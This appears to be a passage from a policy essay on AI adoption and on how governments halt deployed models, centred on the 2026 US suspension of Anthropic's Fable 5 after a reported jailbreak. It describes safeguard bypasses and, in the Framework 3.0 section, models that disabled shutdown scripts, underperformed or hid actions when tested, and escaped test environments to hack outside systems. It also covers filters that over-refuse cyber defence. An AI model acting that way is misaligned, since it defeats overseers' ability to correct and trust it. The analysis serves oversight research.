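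The table is hard to reconcile with the view that state involvement always means less AI use. The two countries with the highest rates have governments that direct their economies firmly. The United States regulates AI lightly and is home to many of the leading AI companies, but its rate is less than half that of the United Arab Emirates. France, where the AI Act applies, is 16.5 percentage points ahead of the United States.

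It is still only a correlation. The Emirates and Singapore are small and rich, and their governments have mostly promoted AI, so their high rates are weak evidence about the effect of making companies wait for approval. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes the leading countries' high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that about 67 per cent of people in the Emirates trust AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. Good policy may have created that trust, or the government may have found AI easy to promote because people already liked it. Better products can also raise adoption without a change in law. Microsoft links South Korea's jump in late 2025 to the arrival of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better at Korean.

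To isolate the effect of control, a researcher would need to follow the same countries before and after a rule took effect. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that Microsoft's data cover 147 economies. That is enough for such a study, but the series begins only in 2025, after China's filing rules and the AI Act had become law.

Use by individuals is also a poor guide to productivity, which is what Ding's theory is about. In Microsoft's table, individual use is about 31 per cent in both Denmark and Poland, but in Eurostat's 2025 survey, Danish firms were five times as likely as Polish ones to use AI.

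The share of workers who use AI is a poor measure of how much a country gains from it. The gain in output per hour is roughly that share, times the share of their hours AI helps with, times the fraction of time saved in those hours. In a hypothetical country where 70 per cent of workers use AI for 2 per cent of their hours and save a fifth of that time, the gain is 0.28 per cent (0.70 × 0.02 × 0.20). In another, 31 per cent use it for 10 per cent of their hours and also save a fifth of that time, so the gain is more than twice as large, at 0.62 per cent. This calculation leaves out the gains from reorganising whole firms, which are larger according to Ding.

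People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of users in the Chinese survey ask questions, 47.8 per cent work on images or video and 32.5 per cent produce work summaries, minutes or slides. With 700 million users in total, the last group is about 230 million people. Nobody knows how much these documents add to GDP.

### AI Plus

China promotes the adoption of AI as well as screening it. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, with an "intelligent economy" and society expected by 2035.

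The filing procedure and the plan mostly apply to different uses of AI. A factory that uses AI to inspect its own parts doesn't have to file, and the plan encourages this kind of use. If Ding is right that power comes from productive use across many industries, China has put its strictest control on public chatbots, which matter less for power. Delaying them may do little to weaken the country in the long run, at least as long as officials leave factories and offices alone.

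There is some evidence of real industrial use. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) says that over 30 per cent of manufacturers "above designated size", in practice those with at least 20 million yuan (roughly $2.9 million) in yearly revenue, use AI. It describes uses ranging from design and production to quality control and maintenance. An official at the internet center told Xinhua that AI had helped one energy company cut production-line defects from 3 per thousand to 0.5 per thousand, but this is a single example that the official chose to make a point.

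The official figures don't separate productive use from use for show. A firm counts as an adopter whether AI runs its production line or drafts an occasional email. When the European Central Bank asked euro-area firms about their use of AI, few of those using it called their use significant. China's count of more than 30,000 smart factories refers to the "basic" level, the lowest grade. Its 2027 target includes smart devices, and Wang reports that Chinese internet users come across smart hardware mainly through wearables and consumer electronics. China could therefore get a good part of the way to its target through sales of wearables.

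There is little direct evidence that firms are pretending to adopt AI. Ding quotes the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which found in 2023, two years before AI Plus, that many companies "do not really use large models". In July 2025, Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, which suggests that China's leaders worry about local officials chasing the same fashionable industries. A numerical target gives those officials another reason to report adoption, but real adoption should eventually show up in productivity figures.

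Productivity is also where China most needs help. Ding cites one estimate that China's growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding workers or capital, fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after. The economy still grew by roughly 7 per cent a year or more over that second decade, largely through investment, and China's weight in the world rose. So a country can gain power for ten years or longer with weak productivity growth, which makes it harder to use Ding's theory to predict the next decade.

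### If the frontier decides

In both testimonies, Ding says that his claim concerns long-run economic competition and has less bearing on prestige, control over supply chains and military power, where it may be right to focus on who invents first.

Many people who write about an AI race care most about something Ding sets aside, the power they think a country gains directly from having the most capable model. A model that finds security flaws no one else can find would be useful to an intelligence agency with a few hundred operators, whether or not the country's businesses used AI. If AI systems also do much of the work of building better ones, a small lead could grow. Nuclear weapons are a precedent, since the first countries to have them gained power long before nuclear technology had spread through any economy.

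The Soviet Union is evidence for both sides. It spread new technology badly, as Ding says, and its economy fell further and further behind. But it was also a military superpower for more than forty years, and its neighbours had reason to fear it despite this weakness.

Which view is right depends mostly on how fast a country can turn a capability into an advantage and how fast rivals catch up. A six-month lead does little for an economy that needs decades to reorganise around a new technology, but it could matter a great deal to someone breaking into a rival's networks if the rival can't repair them in that time. Where strong models are open-weight and soon copied, the lead is short, and how a country uses widely available models matters more. Where a lead keeps growing, or one use of it is enough to do lasting damage, being at the frontier matters more than the factors Ding measures.

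Diffusion matters even in war. Ding points out that a military may be the first to field an advanced system yet slow to adopt it across its branches. But a state can order its armed forces to adopt a technology, and deployment controls mostly leave them free to do so. The AI Act, for instance, exempts military uses.

How much deployment control weakens a country depends on which view is right. If power depends on how widely a country uses AI, a control does more harm the longer it lasts and the more industries it reaches. If power depends on having the most advanced model, keeping a finished model from the public does much less harm, because the government can still use it. The remaining harm is lost sales, which companies use to help pay for the next model. Someone who opposes deployment control because of a race to build the most advanced model therefore has to show that the lost sales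 would slow training, and 18 days without Fable 5 is unlikely to have done that.

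## How a government stops a model already in use

To stop a model already in use, a government has to detect a danger, judge how serious it is, order a remedy, make the company comply, check that the remedy works and restore access. When the US government suspended Fable 5, it went through all six steps in under three weeks, mostly without rules written for the purpose. Whether the suspension was worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm it prevented.

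| Step | What happened | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Amazon's researchers find a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic and the government | By 11 June |
| Judge | Officials decide that the finding is a national security threat | 11–12 June |
| Order | The Commerce Department sends Anthropic a letter | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. |
| Comply | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone | 12 June, about 10 p.m. |
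| Check | Anthropic builds a new safeguard and government researchers test it | 14–30 June |
| Restore | Selected American organisations get Mythos 5 back, then everyone gets Fable 5 | 26 June and 1 July |

### A warning from an investor

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

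The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days of the launch and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

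The government may have had a larger part in the discovery than this suggests. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a Politico source who said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. It also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If so, the danger was already real when officials heard of it, but nobody has published evidence of such use.

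Either way, the state relied on a private company to notice the problem. That can work well when the company has skilled researchers and early access, as Amazon did. But a company may keep its next finding to itself if its last report led to the withdrawal of a partner's main product, and Amazon's own employees joked that the company had "snitched". A competitor, on the other hand, may be tempted to report too eagerly.

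### Two judgements of the same report

The official reason, given in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, put the case more strongly, saying that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

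Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it uncovered were minor. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

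Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could check much of it, because anyone can run the same requests through the other models. The government released no technical evidence. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

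Anthropic judged what this jailbreak had unlocked, while officials seem to have worried more about what a better jailbreak might unlock in a model with Mythos-level abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it did not matter that weaker models had succeeded at Amazon's tasks. But the worry then applied to Fable 5 from the day it launched, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection.

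Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency's trust in Anthropic had fallen after the company added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. Amazon's report may therefore have affected when the government acted more than whether it acted.

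Press accounts also suggest that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no company can build them, and Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable 5. If they are right, a government that requires such safeguards can justify stopping any model at any time.

### An order under export law

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m.

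Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a single company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers. The June letter applied to foreign nationals anywhere. It could cover those living in the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil as exporting it to that person's country.

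Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm calls the use of those grounds against every foreign person in every country unprecedented.

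The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the user sees only answers. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

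Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might reply. A foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access could in effect give away the technology. The essay still finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat each answer as a release of the model, since the same regulations don't treat compiled software as a release of the source code, which an engineer might laboriously recover from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government's authority is plausible because some of the model's answers might themselves count as technology for making cyber weapons, but he doubts that this would justify a ban on all foreign access.

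Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Doubts about the law matter for safety as well as fairness, because a judge who suspended an order would also remove whatever protection it gave. Anthropic obeyed the letter while calling it a misunderstanding, but another company might go to court.

### Compliance and its cost

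Anthropic obeyed the letter in less than five hours. It could do so because it hosts the models. The order also hampered the repair. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees may keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault, and Anthropic's foreign staff had no exemption until 26 June.

Most users lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next-best model. Anthropic kept its older models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and competitors' models were unaffected. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, except those whose software automatically switches to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised these firms to search their tools for every connection to the two models and to find out which foreign employees could reach them. It also warned that moving work to another model might require new testing and a review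 of promises to customers. There is no good estimate of the total cost.

Taking away Mythos 5 also made some American networks a little harder to defend. Its users were mainly organisations looking for flaws in important software before attackers could find them, and they lost access for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had also reduced the cyber capabilities of American allies. If the government feared that hostile states would attack American networks, the withdrawal worked partly against its aim during that time.

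The suspension may concern investors for longer than users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the chance of another shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. The company's last funding round valued it at $965 billion.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

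The version with fewer safeguards came back sooner because the government could read a list of 100 organisations and decide whether it trusted each of them. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so the government's confidence had to rest on the safeguards.

Anthropic changed the safeguards but not the underlying model. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were strong too, their judgement weakens the claim that Fable 5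 had to come off the market.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless work, especially routine coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse, with more limits on coding and refusals of even basic biology questions. For these users, the drawbacks of the intervention continued after 1 July.

The company made promises about the future as well. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and watch for new ones around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google it has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, with four criteria:

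- how much the jailbreak adds to what a user could do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and cited appropriate safeguards, but he did not set out a test that another company could apply to its own model. He formally withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

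### Testing before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to find such problems before a launch. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a secret test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Since trusted partners usually get a model before the public, the government could see it well over a month before general release.

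An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had lobbied for 14. The order also rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence for new models. The letter to Anthropic rested on export law, so it did not formally contradict this, but in practice it required a licence for a new model while agencies were still designing the voluntary scheme.

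The US government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, all approved by the government. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

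General release followed 13 days after the preview began. That wait was only five days shorter than the Fable 5 suspension, but much less disruptive, because nobody had to stop using a tool they already had. Early testing moves the first two steps to a time when mistakes do less harm, but it can't replace the later steps. The government had also helped test Fable 5 before release, and Amazon still found something new within days.

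The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), signed on 29 September, adds commitments by companies. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could help with the judging step, which went badly in June, because they would know a company's safeguards without working for the company or the White House. But the accord is voluntary and does not settle who may order a model off the market.

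Congress could settle that by law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, as Yona explains in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It would give emergency shutdowns a firmer legal basis than export law does. But it would probably not have covered Fable 5, because the power begins only after a catastrophe, and officials acted to prevent harm when nobody had publicly shown that any had occurred.

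### China's powers after launch

In addition to the filing procedure, the Interim Measures let Chinese regulators suspend a service already in use, so they do not need to use export law to stop it. Officials also know whom to contact, because each filed provider has already dealt with its provincial regulator.

China also has an official incident standard for generative AI services, published in 2025 by TC260, the committee behind the filing tests. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity, as Chinese emergency plans generally do. These levels let a provider and the authorities decide in advance how strongly to respond, a decision Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to improvise. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents and most other network operators four hours. Those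 deadlines cover only reporting, and a chatbot giving a hacker useful advice may not count as a cybersecurity incident.

The quickest Chinese example came during the national university entrance exam of June 2025, which more than 13 million students took. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs during the exam, and the chatbots told users this was to keep the exam fair. Press reports left it unclear whether officials had ordered the shutdown or the companies had agreed on it themselves. The rest of each chatbot kept working. The exam was an easy case because its dates were public, so people knew when the shutdown would end, and because photographing the paper was obviously cheating.

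Action against products already on the market has been much slower. The CAC began a three-month campaign against abuses of AI at the end of April 2025, and in June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending apps, mini-programs and AI agents. Many had probably been available for months. The first stage of a campaign reported in July 2026 dealt with more than 14,000, so either enforcement had become more thorough or offending products were appearing faster than officials could remove them.

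Neither example is much like the Fable 5 case. They show that China can switch off a known feature on a known date and remove thousands of small products in a sweep, but it is unclear from them how quickly its officials would recognise a dangerous ability in a leading model, or how they would weigh a company's claim that its competitors' models could do the same.

### The European Commission's powers

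Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before asking for such a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

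These powers rest on a law written for the purpose and give the company a chance to answer, both of which critics found missing in the American order. They are also slower. The code of practice that both OpenAI and Anthropic signed calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission has no deadline for acting on it.

The Commission's first large cases concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped from test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI and hacked other systems. American lawmakers were already citing one such breach, at the AI platform Hugging Face, when the kill switch bill appeared in July. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations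 as soon as that month. If the July breach is among the incidents, the investigation will begin about four and a half months after it.

The delay may be reasonable, since the companies had already disclosed the escapes and could start repairs themselves. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, in which case the Commission could not act at all. In a fast-moving emergency in Europe, a national authority using an older law may still be more likely to act than the Commission, as Italy's data protection regulator did against ChatGPT in 2023.

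### When an order is worth giving

A simple example shows how speed trades off against accuracy. Suppose misuse of a model causes 10 units of harm a day, and the company alone would take 30 days to fix the fault. A government order takes effect after 2 days but stops only 60 per cent of the harmful use, because some users switch to other tools. Over the remaining 28 days, the order prevents 6 units of harm a day, or 168 in total.

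Now suppose that the alarm is false. The suspension prevents nothing and costs honest users 5 units a day until the government lifts it after 18 days, for a total of 90. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the order is worthwhile when

p × 168 > (1 − p) × 90

which holds when p is above 90 / (168 + 90), or about 35 per cent. An official who thinks the danger slightly less likely than not should still give the order. The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

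| Change to the example | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Cost if the alarm is false | Order pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 90 | 35% |
| Company alone needs only 5 days | 18 | 90 | 83% |
| Order takes 10 days to work | 120 | 90 | 43% |
| Order reaches 30% of harmful use | 84 | 90 | 52% |
| Government lifts a mistaken order after 5 days | 168 | 25 | 13% |
| Order blocks only the risky function, at 1 unit a day | 168 | 18 | 10% |

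The company's own speed matters most, because an order that takes longer than the company's repair prevents nothing. No one can know whether Anthropic would have built its new classifier as quickly without pressure. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access, while the company thought there was little to fix.

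The calculation so far ignores honest users' losses when the danger is real. They lose the model for 28 days at 5 units a day, or 140 units, which reduces the net gain from the suspension to 28. The order then does more good than harm on average only if the danger is more than about 76 per cent likely. For the narrower order in the last row, the same correction raises the threshold only from about 10 to 11 per cent, because blocking one function does honest users little harm. A government therefore gains more from being able to act narrowly than from being able to act a few days sooner.

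The June order was narrowly written but led to a complete shutdown. The remedy that ended it was much closer to the last row of the table. If a classifier had blocked the disputed requests from the start, users would have had some coding requests refused instead of losing the whole model, but someone had to build the classifier first. A government could ask developers to have such partial restrictions ready before launch, which the Chinese chatbots' removable photo features suggest is possible.

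This calculation depends on the size of the harm, the number officials know least about. At 100 units a day instead of 10, the original order would prevent 1,680 units and be justified at a probability of misuse of about 5 per cent. An official who fears a devastating cyberattack can therefore defend a suspension on weak evidence. But if Anthropic was right that weaker models gave the same help, the order prevented almost no harm, and even certainty that people were misusing Fable 5 would not have justified it.

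## Whether governments look for the right dangers

Officials deciding whether to stop a model need to estimate the harm it could do, and they can rarely do so unless somebody has tested for that harm. The safety argument therefore depends on what governments test for and whether they want to act on a bad result, since acting may embarrass an important company or slow an industry they are promoting.

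### What Chinese officials look for

China's filing tests mostly check whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Chinese officials do know about such dangers. In September 2024 TC260, the standards committee behind the filing tests, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework discussed the risks of frontier models at some length. Version 2.0 followed a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the new version showed growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content.

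TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The agency that runs the filing tests therefore helped to describe dangers that those tests leave out. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers three kinds of misbehaviour that industry reports had described:

- Models that received an order to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
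- Models that noticed they were being tested did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done.
- Models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The committee also warns that people can use AI to launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, that users can remove the safeguards from open models, and that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control.

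But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and it counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they interrupt the supply of chips and software. Most of the practical work around it also has more ordinary aims:

- TC260's 90-page report on AI agents concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
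- A state-led safety benchmark under construction in July 2026 targeted data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported.
- The AI clause that China added to its Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Opinion inside the Chinese system is divided. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control over AI was possible but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

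The most senior statement came from Xi Jinping, who called in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 for early warning and emergency response systems, AI that is "always under human control", and measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she was less sure what he meant by it. In Chinese policy "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she saw no clear sign that the leadership worries about models developing aims of their own. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Beijing was taking safety more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, but pointed out that China still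 places few requirements on the underlying models.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes differing impressions from two visitors to the conference where Xi spoke. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information. He also found that AI companies treat safety as a set of rules to comply with, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo saw a major change in thinking, led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes in Beijing. The accounts are compatible because Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing researchers. The regulators matter more for the safety argument because they decide what reaches the public.

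### What developers publish

Officials, customers and outside researchers could also learn about dangers from developers' own test results, but Chinese developers publish few of them. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only 9 of those (1.1 per cent of all releases) had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the company had disclosed some safety information but no result for that specific model.

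The count covers only what companies have published, and they may have tested many more models in private. They also do not have to publish the results of their filing tests, but those results mostly concern content and would not fill the gap on cyberattacks or weapons.

Counting every release equally also makes the share look smaller. If a company publishes a full safety report on its main model and then releases ten smaller versions without one, it scores 1 out of 11, though the report may tell users most of what they need to know. The period begins in 2021, before ChatGPT, when hardly any developer in any country tested for these dangers. A fairer measure would count only each company's most capable model each year and apply the same rule to American developers. Even then, a published result can come from a poor test.

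Even with these allowances, nine results at launch is very few. A safety report that appears a month later comes too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model once it is released.

Outside testing fills part of the gap. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that scores models from several countries on a risk index, which rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that over one year the highest index reached by any model rose 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track the highest score so far, so they can only rise, and they don't measure the risk of a typical model. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. For cyberattacks,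 the scores of models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, rose early and then fell, which suggests that these companies improved their safeguards even if they published little about it.

Later results were more worrying. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The jump coincided with a new version of the platform, so some of it may come from changes in the tests.

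The examples in version 3.0 of the framework resemble incidents that American companies and researchers had disclosed, including the escape of the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. So Chinese officials may be learning how advanced models behave largely from what foreign companies disclose. They could be slower to notice the same behaviour at home if Chinese companies publish little and the filing tests don't check for it.

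### Who can test a model and who can stop it

Testing for dangerous capabilities is specialist work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures whether models can plan laboratory work, break into systems and complete long tasks without help. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten or more years of experience, in 2025. In 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level tasks. Testers need to know how to attack a network and how to get a model to perform at its best, skills that officials don't need for checking a model's answers against a list of political topics.

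| | Who has the skill to test | Who can stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the NSA for cyber | Commerce Department, through export law | The testers cannot block a release |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, universities, standards bodies | CAC | The compulsory tests mostly concern content |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts | The Commission | New powers and a small technical staff |

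The table shows the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in both Washington and Beijing. The American center is also small, probably with dozens of staff. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing American preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks.

China has no single body like the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which several organisations launched in February 2025, is a network, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester, because it trains large models itself and so understands how they work. He found little public evidence that it can demand access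 to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might examine.

The EU comes closest to having skill and power in one institution, since the Commission can test a general-purpose model itself and have it withdrawn. The Commission's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many other duties. The Commission has not yet shown that it can find a danger that a company has missed.

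### How a central inspector goes wrong

An inspector who looks for the wrong danger approves dangerous models and blocks safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies submit 1,000 models for approval and 20 of them are dangerous. A good test for the danger catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe models, or 98. A test for something unrelated blocks dangerous and safe models at the same 10 per cent rate, so it catches only 2 of the 20. Companies with safe models are equally affected by both tests, but under the second, 18 dangerous models go on sale with official approval, compared with 4 under the first.

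China's filing tests are probably somewhat better than the second case at catching dangerous models, since a company that can train a model to refuse political requests can also train it to refuse requests for malicious code. But a long list of filings is no evidence that the models are safe in this sense.

Wrongly blocking a model can do harm as well as cost money. Loke, another contributor to the conference report, describes how defenders responding to the attack on Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, after a company's own filter stopped an American model from helping with cyber defence. A government that demanded stricter filters everywhere would cause more such refusals.

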